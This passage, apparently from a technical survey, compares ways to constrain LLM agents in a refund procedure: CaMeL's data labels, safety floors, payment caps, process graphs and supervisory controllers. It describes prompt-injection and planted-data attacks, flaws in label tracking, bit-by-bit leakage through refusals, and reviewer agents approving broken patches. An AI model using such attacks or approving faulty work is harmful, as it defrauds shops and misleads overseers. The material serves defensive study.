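More flexible plans have more branches where a wrong answer can misdirect the agent. Foerster and colleagues studied agents that operate a computer through its screen, whose planner has to prepare for screens it hasn't seen. These agents' plans averaged about 40 conditional branches, compared with about four for tasks with ordinary tools. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models that look at the screen before each action.

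### How CaMeL tracks data

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, combines a plan made in advance with labels on the data. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request, but no untrusted data, and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the plan and calls the tools.
3. When the plan needs information from untrusted text, a quarantined model without tools extracts it.
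4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. A value computed from others inherits their restrictions.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written as an ordinary Python function examines the arguments and their labels, and allows or refuses the call.

One of Nikolaou and colleagues' rules for payments, in the notation used earlier, is

□(pay → ¬(recipient untrusted ∨ amount untrusted)).

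In a refund plan, this rule would have the following effect:

```python
message = read_message(case)           # untrusted
order = ask_reader(message, "order")   # untrusted: comes from message
price = look_up_price(order)           # untrusted: depends on order
pay(customer_account, price)           # refused
```

The price comes from the shop's database, but the customer's message determined which price was looked up. The label records this, so the rule would have stopped the £600 payment. It would also stop the correct £30 payment, which depends on the message in the same way. To pay anyone, the shop has to declare some untrusted values acceptable, such as an order number that the customer picked from a list. Information-flow researchers call this declaration an endorsement.

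CaMeL normally treats the person making the request as trusted. A customer asking for a refund has a reason to cheat, so the shop would have to label the customer's words as untrusted.

### What later work found about CaMeL

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants instructions in the data an agent reads. They combined 16 tasks with nine attacks. They also tested their own agent, Randori, which tracks labels under rules they proved sound in Lean.

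| System | Model | Tasks completed without attacks | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL without policies | GPT-5.2 | 67% | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL without policies | MiMo-v2.5 | 71% | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL with policies | GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL with policies | MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 75% | 2 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 65% | 0 of 432 |

The attack totals for CaMeL differ because some runs didn't finish. With only 16 tasks, the completion rates are uncertain by 19 to 27 percentage points either way.

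On these tasks, CaMeL's policies reduced its usefulness by nearly half and stopped only a few more attacks. Planning in advance had already stopped most attacks, because in 97 of the 144 combinations the attack needed an action that a plan for the user's task would never contain. But in one task, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. For that task, CaMeL's planner sometimes wrote a program with a branch for every tool, so text in the file could trigger any action. A process graph with an edge from one router to every tool would have the same weakness.

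AgentDojo's attacks plant instructions, but an attacker can also plant false data. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested planted text that passes for trusted data. These attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against leading defences for agents, while planted instructions succeeded at most 0.7%.

Nikolaou and colleagues ran 97 AgentDojo tasks from four areas without attacks, using Claude Haiku 4.5. CaMeL completed 49 of them. Their system and CaMeL both blocked 17 tasks on security grounds, and both failed on another 22 because the plan didn't do what the user wanted. A stronger planner would help with those 22 but not with the 17 blocked tasks.

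The tracking itself has gaps. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL updates a variable's label only on the branch that a run takes. A simple refund version would be:

```python
eligible = True                 # trusted constant
if reader_finds_no_fault:       # depends on the customer's message
    eligible = False
```

If a planted sentence convinces the reader that there is a fault, the last line never runs, and `eligible` is still labelled trusted even though the customer's message determined its value. Garby and colleagues also found that inserting an untrusted value into fixed text made the result count as trusted. CaMeL's retry loop runs outside the interpreter, so repeated refusals can reveal secret data one bit at a time. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several agents, has the same problem with untaken branches because it builds on the same interpreter.

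Randori's proof rules out this class of error unless its planner endorses untrusted data. In both successful attacks, the user had asked the agent to pay whatever a document specified, and an attacker had replaced the document. Tracking where data comes from can't distinguish a false bill from a real one in the same file. Without endorsement, Randori blocks the attack, but it also can't pay the real bill.

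*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) tracks data with a type system and a single agent loop, without separating the planner from the reader as CaMeL does, and is about as useful as CaMeL. In its one recorded failure, the agent booked the right hotel but quoted reviews containing another hotel's name, which the benchmark counted as a successful attack.

### A minimum level of caution

A wrong answer from a router can do more harm than a wrong value, because it may let a case skip the checks meant for it. In *Governed Agentic Process Automation*, Pacella, Papadia and Giliberti (2026) prove a guarantee for routers whose options are ordered from least to most cautious. In their example, a contact-centre company sets up accounts for new staff, and a model chooses "standard", "enhanced" or "human approval required" for each person. The policy requires human approval for anyone with high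 data access who is also a manager, an executive or a contractor.

For a case *e*, let *π*(*e*) be the model's answer and *r*(*e*) the least cautious option that the policy allows, called the floor. Let *D*(*e*) be an answer computed by ordinary code, for use when the model's output is invalid. The system then carries out

*g*(*e*) = *D*(*e*) if the model's output is invalid, and otherwise *g*(*e*) = max(*π*(*e*), *r*(*e*)),

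where "max" picks the more cautious option. Floor-safety is the property that, for every case,

*g*(*e*) ⪰ *r*(*e*),

which means that the chosen option is at least as cautious as the floor.

The proof has two cases. If the model's output is invalid, the system uses *D*(*e*), which the designers must compute so that it never falls below the floor. If the output is valid, the system uses the larger of two options, which can't be below either of them. The proof doesn't depend on how the model chose, so it holds for any model.

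The guarantee from Pacella and colleagues depends on a closed, ordered list of options, a correct policy, and trustworthy, validated fields describing each case. It doesn't cover prompt injection or errors in extracting those fields from text. If several rules apply, the system uses the most cautious floor, which satisfies them all. For decisions that the policy settles completely, an "override" mode replaces the model's answer with the required one.

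They tested the design on 166 synthetic staff profiles, 43 of which required human approval.

| Configuration | Required approvals missed, out of 43 | Unnecessary approvals, out of 123 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 alone | 43 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 with the floor | 0 | 0 |
| llama3.1 alone | 0 | 10 |
| llama3.1 with the floor | 0 | 8 |

Qwen2.5 chose "enhanced", one level too low, for all 43 sensitive profiles. It was still right about human approval in 74% of all cases, because most profiles didn't need approval. The floor can't lower an answer, so llama3.1's drop from ten unnecessary approvals to eight must come from variation between runs.

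These results are weak evidence of how well a model would follow a policy it had read, because the researchers deliberately left the policy out of the prompt and both models are small. The perfect record with the floor follows from the design, since the floor and the correct answers come from the same policy. Ordinary code alone also got every case right, and Pacella and colleagues concede that this decision doesn't need a model. A floor is more useful where a policy sets a minimum and leaves the rest to judgement.

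The refund router's answers, from least to most protective of the shop's money, are "eligible", "more information" and "ineligible". If the order number is missing, the floor is "more information", which the line of code suggested earlier for this case already enforces. If the shop has already refunded the item in full, the floor is "ineligible". Code can also approve any other item returned within 30 days, because the policy requires no judgment in that case.

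That leaves late returns that the customer describes as faulty. The records set no useful floor for these, so a misleading message can still lead the model to answer "eligible" wrongly. The floor also doesn't help when the model wrongly refuses a customer whose kettle is broken. Pacella and colleagues leave upper limits on caution to future work.

### How much the shop can lose

The shop can limit the cost of the remaining errors without knowing how often they happen. The earlier bound for a single run, the number of payments times the largest payment allowed, also works for a whole day. If the payment service accepts at most *N* = 200 refunds a day through this procedure, each of at most £50, the shop pays out at most 200 × £50 = £10,000 a day, whatever the models return and even if the approver agrees to everything. This total includes correct refunds, so the wrong ones can't exceed it.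 The typed action interface that Moon and Varshney verify could enforce both limits.

The expected loss is usually much smaller. If a share *p* of *N* daily refunds is wrong and each wrong refund overpays by £*m* on average, the expected daily loss in pounds is *N* × *p* × *m*. If *p* is 20%, close to the lowest failure rate in Luo and colleagues' retail tests, and *m* is £15, the expected loss on 200 refunds a day is 200 × 0.2 × £15 = £600. The true figure would probably be lower, because many failed tasks don't involve overpaying.

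An average of £600 is compatible with very different days.

| Situation | Wrong refunds that day | Loss that day |
|---|---|---|
| independent errors at a rate of 20% | about 40 | usually £430 to £770 |
| a shared fault that affects every refund on one day in five | 200 | £3,000 |
| an attack in which every refund is false and reaches the cap | 200 | £10,000 |

The first two situations have the same expected loss. A shared fault is plausible because the same model handles every case, and a phrase that misleads it once may do so again. In an attack, the £10,000 limit still applies, but the measured error rate no longer does because attackers choose their messages to cause errors.

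A lower cap reduces the worst case, but staff must then handle more refunds outside the procedure. A limit per customer makes an attack harder with less effect on everyone else. With a limit of two refunds a month, each account can receive at most £100 a month, so taking the full £10,000 in a day requires 100 accounts.

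## Measuring what the constraint costs in capability

The refund cap sends larger claims to staff, and most of the other restrictions described so far can delay or turn away legitimate requests. But restrictions can also help, because a model that has less to decide may make fewer mistakes. Two experiments from 2026 measured the net effect and reached opposite conclusions.

### Five procedures with and without a graph

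Luo and colleagues tested STAGE, the graph system on trial at BMO, on five procedures. They compared it with a single agent that read the whole policy and decided for itself what to do next. Both used the same model and ran the same cases three times each. The main measure, Pass^3, is the share of cases that a system gets right in all three runs. This measure is strict, since a system with an independent 80% chance of success in each run has a Pass^3 of only about 51% (0.8³).

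| Procedure | Steps in the graph | Pass^3 of the single agent | Pass^3 of STAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral abuse | 6 | 73–88% | 89–96% |
| Retail customer service | 5 | 28–60% | 65–73% |
| Telecom customer service | 13 | 25–33% | 58–93% |
| Disputed card payments | 26 | 24–54% | 70–96% |
| Payslip fraud | 25 | 18–27% | 63–82% |

The ranges cover four models for the first three procedures, which come from public benchmarks, and three models for the bank's own two procedures. STAGE raised Pass^3 in all 18 combinations of procedure and model, by 7.5 to 66 percentage points.

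When STAGE used GPT-5.6 Luna on card disputes, its single-run success rate and its Pass^3 were both 96%. The two can only be equal if 48 of the 50 cases succeeded every time and the other two failed every time. Rerunning those two wouldn't help, but a consistent fault should be easier to trace than an intermittent one.

Luo and colleagues changed one feature at a time, keeping the graph the same, to find out which features mattered. The table gives Pass^3 for two models on two procedures.

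| Version | Telecom, GPT-5.6 Luna | Telecom, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Disputes, GPT-5.6 Luna | Disputes, Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| single agent, no graph | 32.5% | 25% | 54% | 24% |
| graph, but the model picks the next step | 45% | 20% | 84% | 34% |
| graph, but every step gets the full policy | 70% | 25% | 64% | 16% |
| STAGE | 92.5% | 72.5% | 96% | 90% |

Letting the model pick the next step lowered scores by 12 to 56 points. In that version, the model could jump to any step in the graph, even one that no edge led to, which is much more freedom than the refund procedure's route step allows. With Claude Haiku 4.5, two of the half-constrained versions did worse than the version with no graph.

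The single agent also skipped required work. In the longest card disputes, it reached the right outcome without attempting anything forbidden in 72% to 77% of runs, depending on the model. But it never completed all the required operations, while STAGE did so in 70% to 91% of runs. The bank's cases are synthetic and private, so outsiders can't repeat this part of the experiment.

### The whole procedure in one prompt

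In *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks*, Dennis, Diamond and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 follow three procedures in conversations with a simulated customer. In one version, LangGraph moved the conversation from step to step and added only the current step's instructions to the prompt. In the other, the prompt contained the entire flowchart, and the model chose each next step itself. Each version handled 200 conversations per procedure.

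A Claude Sonnet model then rated every conversation from 1 to 5 on five criteria, without being told which version had produced it. A conversation failed if it scored 3 or less on task completion.

| Procedure | Steps | Failures with the flowchart in the prompt | Failures under LangGraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel booking | 14 | 11.5% | 24% |
| Zoom technical support | 14 | 0.5% | 9% |
| Insurance claims | 55 | 5% | 17% |

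Under LangGraph, some travel conversations ended before the customer had what they needed, and others looped between the same steps. In insurance, a wrong step early on led to the wrong questions and then to the wrong decision about coverage.

Dennis and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rescore all 1,200 conversations, because a judge may prefer text written freely by a model from its own family. The free version was still significantly better in 11 of 15 comparisons and significantly worse in none. Its lead in naturalness almost disappeared, but its leads in task completion, accuracy and consistency remained.

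One of their examples is less convincing. A customer asks for a trip to Spain for four people with a budget of €2,600, and the agent under LangGraph treats this as the total. The customer then explains that the budget is per person. Dennis and colleagues blame the graph for losing this detail between steps, but in the published excerpt the customer hadn't mentioned it before then.

### Why the two experiments disagree

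One likely reason is that the studies used different models. Luo and colleagues chose inexpensive ones, as a bank with many cases might. Dennis and colleagues used a stronger model and suggest that weaker ones may still need the guardrails. The largest flowchart in their study takes up about 4,000 tokens, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could evidently follow it while talking to a customer. Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, fell from 90% to 16% on card disputes when each step came with the bank's full policy.

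The two graphs also chose the next step differently. In STAGE, each step returns a typed result and code then selects the next step. In the LangGraph version, an extra model call read the conversation at each branching point and picked an edge. Each of these calls could pick the wrong edge, and the model wasn't given the whole flowchart. The experiment is therefore good evidence against building a graph this way, but weaker evidence against graphs in which code picks the edge.

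STAGE's single-agent baseline also received the policy but not the graph. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model than those in the test, drafted STAGE's graphs, and people reviewed them. Some of STAGE's lead may therefore come from this preparation rather than from code controlling the order of steps. Dennis and colleagues avoided this problem by giving both versions the same flowchart. Testing a free agent with STAGE's reviewed graph in its prompt would help settle the question, but Luo and colleagues don't report such a test.

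The scoring also differs, since Luo and colleagues checked the outcome of each case, while Dennis and colleagues had a model rate the conversation. The agents in the Dennis study had no tools, so they could not book a flight or pay a claim. Dennis and colleagues accept that a graph may be more useful when an agent works with databases and other outside systems.

Dennis and colleagues also ran each scenario only once per version, so they couldn't measure how consistent either version is. This doesn't explain the disagreement, because STAGE also improved single-run success in all 18 combinations, by 2.5 to 63.4 points.

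### An average doesn't rule out a forbidden action

Neither set of success rates measures whether an agent *can* take a forbidden action. Suppose the shop tests a free agent on 200 refunds and it never pays without approval. The true rate of unapproved payments could still be as high as 1.5%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, 200 refunds a day would include an average of three unapproved payments. The proof about the refund graph guarantees zero unapproved payments with any model, provided the running system matches the graph.

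An unconstrained agent with higher average scores may still be the better choice for a travel enquiry, where the worst result is a poor suggestion. For payments, the shop has to decide how many extra failed cases it would accept in return for the guarantee.

### Do stronger models need less structure?

The disagreement suggests that more capable models need less structure. *It's Not the Capability* (Cho, 2026) tested this in 432 runs, one for each combination of six models, three prompts and 24 small tasks, such as correcting a configuration file or reporting a value in a fixed format. The light prompt contained little more than the task. The balanced prompt added a four-step process and a list of permitted files, and the strict prompt set out six stages with explicit criteria for success.

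| Model | Light | Balanced | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.8% | 58.3% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 87.5% | 75.0% | 91.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.8% | 95.8% | 87.5% |
| Qwen3.5:2B | 0% | 58.3% | 4.2% |
| LLaMA 3.2 | 16.7% | 4.2% | 20.8% |
| Gemma4:e2B | 91.7% | 91.7% | 91.7% |

The results don't fit the rule. Of the three large models, one did best with the least structure and another with the most. The three small models varied just as much.

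However, the structure existed only in the prompt, and no code enforced it. All 18 of Gemini's failures under the two longer prompts were answers in the wrong format. Cho suspects that the instructions about stages led the model to describe its work instead of returning only the data. Software that requests one typed value at a time might avoid this. Each figure also comes from running 24 tasks once each, so the 17-point gap between Qwen3.5-122B's best and worst results amounts to four tasks.

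Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested larger models on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. A scaffold, also called a harness, is the software around a model that supplies its instructions and tools and decides when it stops. Starace compared three:

- a free loop in which the model alternates between thinking and acting
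- a team of three roles, in which one plans, one acts and one reviews
- a planner that writes out all the steps before an executor begins

The choice of scaffold changed accuracy by up to 28 points. The largest change was for Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest of three Anthropic models, which correctly answered 56% of the harder questions in the free loop and 84% in the team. On the easier questions, the scaffold mattered less for the stronger of these models. The gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so they did not shrink steadily as the models got stronger.

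These figures leave out runs that failed because of a fault in Anthropic's service. If those runs count as wrong answers, the gap for Opus on the harder questions is 14 points. The free loop also had different tools from the other two scaffolds, including another way of searching the web, so the gap isn't due to structure alone. In all three scaffolds, the model made its own plan for each question, so the experiment is evidence against the simple rule but not about fixed graphs.

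*Harness-Bench* (2026) is broader, with ten models, seven harnesses and 274 tasks. Stronger models were clearly less sensitive to the harness on one measure of success (a rank correlation of −0.73), but there was little relationship on another (+0.16). A team that switches to a stronger model should therefore repeat its tests before dropping the graph.

### Work without a known procedure

Software repair is harder to plan than a refund because the file an agent should read next depends on what it found in the last one. In Lean4Agent, Wang and colleagues use software repair as an example of work that needs exploration, and answering questions about research papers as an example of work that benefits from a detailed procedure.

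Fixed procedures for software repair once kept up with free agents. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) reports that in 2024 a system called Agentless achieved competitive results by following a fixed sequence of finding the faulty code, writing a repair and validating it. *Putting It All into Context* (2025) used models that could read very long texts, without any tools, and outperformed more complex pipelines by 3% to 6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 50.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of 500 real software faults, in a single step.

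Agents that decide their own steps now do far better. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran Claude Opus 5.5 in three harnesses that allow this. The model solved 93% to 95% of 391 problems from the same benchmark, and 36 to 38 of the 45 hardest. But models have improved greatly since 2024, so these figures don't show how well a fixed repair pipeline would do with Claude Opus 5.5.

Thompson (2025), in *Managing the Stochastic*, argues for fixed workflows in programming. His design checks the output of every step that a model carries out, and the workflow advances only if the output passes. Otherwise, the model gets the error message and tries again, up to a limit. On three small programming tasks, this raised the success rates of some models with up to 15 billion parameters by as much as 66 percentage points, at 1.2 to 2.1 times the cost.

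Those tasks are far smaller than repairing a large program. A check can show that a patch is wrong, but the model still has to find the right one, and a fixed sequence of steps may not allow it to go back and look elsewhere.

Agents that are free to look elsewhere also fail on many tasks. On SWE-Bench Pro, another benchmark of repair tasks, the best of four such agents with models from 2025 solved 43.7% of 730 tasks and the worst solved 19.5%, according to nilenso's *Reference Tables*.

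Unconstrained agents also fail in characteristic ways. *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (2026) lists the tools a single agent used on tasks it failed to solve. On one task, it read source code 138 times, made four edits and never ran a test. On another, it made 66 edits without producing a working repair. A process graph could force such an agent to test its patch, but it could not make the agent find the fault.

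Some developers therefore add fixed checks to an unconstrained agent. *XFlow* (2026) describes an executable protocol that raised a coding agent's score on SWE-bench Verified from 77.4% to 79.8%. That gain may be due to chance, because Liu and Han cite research showing that an unchanged agent's scores on this benchmark can differ by up to six points across ten runs.

*StateM* (2026) reports larger effects on individual tasks. GPT-5.5 recovered a damaged database in two of five attempts on its own, and in all five when a check made it preserve the files before running anything destructive. On a task about inserting DNA, checks on the biology raised its successes from zero to five out of five. The researchers picked these tasks as examples, so the average benefit is probably smaller.

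An approval procedure can also block correct work. In *SWE-Team-Bench* (2026), teams of coding agents have to get a patch reviewed, approved and signed off. Some teams wrote a correct patch but never finished the procedure, either because an agent responsible for a gate didn't sign off or because the team ran out of turns. These runs produced 18% of the correct patches with GPT-6.1 Sol, 38% with Claude Opus 5.5 and 26% with DeepSeek-V3.2.

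Completing the procedure was also a poor sign of success. Only 36.7%, 27.1% and 18.8% of the completed runs, in the same order, had produced a working patch. Many of the others failed for the trivial reason that their patches contained lines from a test-setup header, yet the reviewing agents had approved them.

### What a fixed graph costs to run

Splitting a procedure into steps can make it cheaper or more expensive to run. The table shows the average model cost per case in four of Luo and colleagues' tests. The last two columns show the cost per success, which is the average cost per case divided by the single-run success rate.

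| Procedure and model | Single agent, per case | STAGE, per case | Single agent, per success | STAGE, per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referral abuse, GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.2¢ | 2.0¢ | 0.2¢ | 2.1¢ |
| Telecom, GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.9¢ | 2.1¢ | 1.9¢ | 2.2¢ |
| Disputes, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6¢ | 20.9¢ | 10.4¢ | 21.9¢ |
| Disputes, Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 7.0¢ | 5.6¢ | 16.2¢ | 6.9¢ |

Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most expensive model to run in STAGE, at 5.3 to 14 times the cost of the single agent. At each step, the model has to record its findings and evidence in a set format and try again if the result is invalid. Whether the extra cost is worthwhile depends on how much a failure costs. In telecom, STAGE with Haiku cost 27 cents more per case and its success rate was 41 percentage points higher, so each additional success cost about 67 cents, which is cheap if a failed case means a phone call to staff.

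By contrast, Dennis and colleagues found that the free version cost 1.3 to 1.4 times as much as their LangGraph version. The LangGraph version made 1.2 to 1.7 times as many model calls, but every call in the free version included the whole flowchart. An insurance conversation cost 22 cents with the free version and 17 cents with the LangGraph version.

How the steps share information also affects token use. *Structured State Management for Agentic Data Pipelines* (Asthana, DeLuca and Patel, 2026) measured the tokens used to repeat failed work. A single agent used 904 on average. Splitting the work into fixed steps raised the average to 1,632, because each retry had to reread the earlier results. When the steps shared a structured record, the average fell to 436. These figures exclude the work of writing and maintaining the graph.

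### Measuring it for one procedure

Since results vary so much between models and designs, a shop would have to measure the effect on its own refunds. The following test isolates the effect of who controls the order of the steps.

1. Draw several hundred past requests at random, including those the refund policy doesn't mention, and have staff record the right outcome for each.
2. Fix the model version, the cases, the tools, the context window and the time limit.
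3. Give the model the same reviewed graph in both versions. In one, code follows the edges. In the other, the model reads the graph in its prompt and picks each next step.
4. Connect both versions to a simulated payment service, and run every case at least three times.
5. Compare the versions case by case, and count each kind of failure separately.

The random sample matters because test cases often fit the procedure too well. Dennis and colleagues wrote their scenarios to cover the full range of paths through the flowcharts, so their test doesn't measure what happens when a customer wants something the flowcharts don't include.

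For the second step, *MedicalHarness* (2026) also fixes the random seeds and the software that serves the model. The shop should cut off outside access too, because in early runs by Liu and Han, DeepSeek and Qwen models with web access fetched the published repair in 71% of attempts.

Repeated runs show how much of a measured difference is noise. On the 45 hardest repair problems, Liu and Han found that rerunning the same harness changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as switching harnesses. A test on 45 tasks detects a difference of about 12 percentage points only about half the time, while a test on 445 tasks detects a difference of about five points 80% of the time.

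Similar average success rates can also hide large differences on individual cases. In *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a Qwen model succeeded on 75 of 570 cases in one harness but not a second, and on 59 in the second but not the first. The outcomes therefore differed on 134 cases, although the overall success rates differed by less than three percentage points.

For refunds, the fifth step could use these categories.

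| What to count | Example |
|---|---|
| off-procedure request | the customer wants an exchange, and the graph has no step for it |
| wrongful refusal | the kettle is broken, but the model answers "ineligible" |
| wrongful payment | the shop refunds a television for a returned kettle |
| attempt at a forbidden action | the model calls the payment service before anybody has approved |

An evaluation should count forbidden attempts even when software blocks them, because they show what the model would do without the block. Requests that the procedure doesn't cover need their own category, because a better model in the same slots still couldn't handle them. Somebody has to extend the graph or serve those customers another way.

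### How many cases the graph must cover

Suppose a free agent handles 80% of all requests correctly, and a graph handles 92% of the requests it covers and fails all the others. These numbers are only an illustration. If the graph covers a share *c* of requests, it succeeds on 0.92 × *c* of them, so it matches the free agent when

0.92 × *c* = 0.80, which gives *c* = 0.80 / 0.92 ≈ 0.87.

The graph therefore has to cover at least 87% of requests to match the free agent. If it covers only 75%, it succeeds on 69% of all requests, 11 points fewer than the free agent, even though it is more reliable on every kind of case it was built for. If the shop estimated both success rates from separate samples of 200 cases, the break-even point could be anywhere from about 80% to 94% because of sampling error alone.

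A sensible design wouldn't simply fail the other requests. Suppose the graph covers 75%, and the free agent succeeds on 86% of those and on 62% of the rest, which again makes 80% overall. If the graph takes the cases it covers and passes the rest to the free agent, the combined success rate is

0.75 × 0.92 + 0.25 × 0.62 = 0.845,

or 84.5%. The combination beats both, but the proof about payments then covers the whole system only if the free agent can't make payments itself. If staff handle the remaining requests instead, the shop keeps the guarantee and pays for the time that a quarter of its requests take.

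The break-even calculation also treats all failures as equally bad. At 87% coverage, each system fails on about 200 of 1,000 requests. For the graph, 130 of these are requests it doesn't cover, which the router can recognise and pass to a person if it has a label for them. The free agent's failures may include payments that nobody approved.

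## Restricting only the consequential actions and leaving the rest free

A refund graph can't handle any request that its author didn't foresee, such as an exchange. The shop could instead write rules only for what must not happen and let an agent choose its own actions. Any run that breaks none of these rules is then permitted, including runs nobody thought of.

Barbaro and colleagues call a graph an imperative model, because it sets out every permitted run, and they call a set of rules a declarative model. Declare, a language for such rules, provides templates with blanks for the steps. Three of these templates would cover a good part of the refund policy.

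| Rule | Declare template | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| the shop pays at most once per run | AtMostOne(pay) | □(pay → ¬X ◇pay) |
| each payment needs its own "yes" | AlternatePrecedence(yes, pay) | □(pay → Y(¬pay S yes)) |
| the run ends with a reply | End(reply) | □◇reply |

Here X means "at the next step", Y means "at the previous step" and S means "since". The second formula requires a "yes" before each payment, with no other payment between the two.

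Barbaro and colleagues prove that these three templates are enough to rewrite any sound workflow net in which no place ever holds more than one token as rules that permit exactly the same runs. For the refund graph, one rule would be that extract may run only if authenticate or ask has run since the last extract. A graph is therefore equivalent to a long list of rules, and the shop can decide which ones it needs.

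### The least restrictive controller

In the 1980s, engineers worked out how to enforce a rule while forbidding as little as possible. Ramadge and Wonham survey this theory in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*. It covers systems that change when events occur at unpredictable moments, such as computer operating systems. A controller can prevent some of these events but not others.

Gu and Zhu (2026), in *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, apply the theory to language model agents. The controller can refuse the agent's own tool calls. It can't refuse a tool's result, a human decision or an outside incident, so its guarantee has to hold whenever these occur. Software computes the controller before the first run:

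1. Start with every state of the system that isn't forbidden.
2. Remove each state from which an event the controller can't prevent may lead out of the set.
3. Remove each state from which no path inside the set leads to a finished run.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

The controller then permits an action exactly when it leads to a state that is still in the set. If the algorithm removes the starting state, no controller can both avoid the forbidden states and always leave a way to finish.

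No other controller can permit more without losing a guarantee. If a controller is safe and always leaves a way to finish, the states its runs can visit include no forbidden state, no unpreventable event leads out of them, and each has a path to the end. Steps 2 and 3 therefore never remove any of these states, so they all remain in the final set.

Suppose the refund agent may use its tools in any order, except that each payment must first receive its own approval.

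| Current state | The approver answers "yes" | The agent pays | The agent sends its final reply | Anything else happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no approval | approved | paid without approval | finished | no approval |
| approved | approved | no approval | finished | approved |

Step 1 leaves out the forbidden state "paid without approval". Step 2 removes nothing, because the approver's answers lead only to permitted states. Step 3 removes nothing either, because the agent can always finish by replying. The controller therefore blocks only payment in the state "no approval".

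The refund graph permits 12 complete sequences of steps. A run includes zero to three questions, then ends with an immediate reply, a refused refund or a paid refund. The controller permits all 12 sequences and infinitely many others.

| Run | Refund graph | Controller |
|---|---|---|
| the approver answers "yes", and the agent pays and replies | permitted | permitted |
| the agent looks up the courier's delivery record before it pays | not permitted | permitted |
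| after a "no", the customer sends a photo and the approver answers "yes" | not permitted | permitted |
| the agent explains how to exchange a kettle | not permitted | permitted |
| the agent asks ten questions | not permitted | permitted |
| the agent reveals an order to somebody it hasn't authenticated | not permitted | permitted |
| the agent pays without asking the approver | not permitted | not permitted |

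The shop would probably welcome the delivery check, the second request and the exchange. It wouldn't want ten questions or the leaked order, so it has to add a rule against each. Whoever writes the rules has to foresee the harmful runs, rather than the useful ones that a graph would have to include.

The controller for this rule is simple enough to find without an algorithm. The algorithm becomes useful when an event the controller can't prevent could turn a permitted action into a forbidden one. Suppose the payment service accepts a payment order at once but sends the money hours later, and the approver can withdraw approval until then. The shop adds a rule that no money may leave after approval is withdrawn. The algorithm now removes three states, one after another.

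| State removed | Reason |
|---|---|
| money sent after a withdrawal | the rule forbids it |
| payment ordered, approval withdrawn | the service may send the money at any moment |
| payment ordered, approval still valid | the approver may withdraw at any moment |

Every payment order leads to the last of these states, so the controller refuses every order and the shop can never pay anybody. To fix this, the shop needs to split each payment into two calls. The first only reserves the money, and the second, which the controller can still refuse, sends it immediately. Gu and Zhu's algorithm exposed the same problem in an agent that releases software, where an incident could freeze all releases after a rollout had begun. They also solved it by splitting the rollout into two phases.

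Gu and Zhu represent each approval as a token in a Petri net, and a payment uses one up. The number of unused approvals is then

(number of "yes" answers) − (number of payments) ≥ 0.

This works for any number of open approvals. The two-state table above does not record a second "yes" that arrives before the first payment, and any finite automaton can count only up to a fixed limit.

The least restrictive controller doesn't necessarily interrupt the agent least often. Suppose a customer's attachment contains a planted instruction to pay at once. The agent opens the attachment in half of all cases and otherwise finishes its work. Once it has read the instruction, each of its proposals has a 90% chance of being the forbidden payment. Opening a file breaks no rule, so the least restrictive controller permits it and then refuses an average of nine payments in those cases, or 4.5 across all cases.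 A stricter controller that also refuses to open the attachment averages one refusal per case. Each refusal requires another model call. This calculation, adapted from an example by Gu and Zhu, assumes that a refusal doesn't change what the agent proposes next, but both controllers are safe even if it does.

The guarantee, like Moon and Varshney's containment theorem, covers the real system only if every consequential action passes through the controller. Gu and Zhu add that outside events must also reach the controller before it permits the next action. If an approver withdraws approval for a payment by phone and nobody records the withdrawal, the controller will still let the payment through. A sandbox can't prevent this, because the agent has done nothing wrong.

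### What a refusal can't achieve

A controller that can only refuse actions can't make the agent act. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) cites older security research that established this limit. The controller can stop the agent from paying without approval, but it can't make the agent pay an approved refund. Nor can it enforce End(reply), because even if it refuses everything except the reply, the agent may keep proposing other actions or stop. Step 3 of the algorithm ensures only that a path to the end remains available.

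In a process graph, the engine starts the reply step and the model only supplies the text, whereas a free agent has to decide to reply.

The shop can sometimes turn a required action into a condition for a later one. If the agent can't look up an order before authenticating the customer, it has to authenticate to get any further. This doesn't work for the reply, because no later action depends on it. Instead, code can send a fixed message if the agent stops without replying. *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing* (2024) extends the theory to controllers that can force some events, and shows that a least restrictive solution still exists. But code can only force actions it can carry out itself, so it can't make a model write a helpful message or make an approver answer.

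### Showing the state or enforcing it

To enforce its rules, the software must track what has already happened. It could instead show this record to the agent and rely on the agent to follow the rules. Zhang and colleagues measured the difference between these two approaches.

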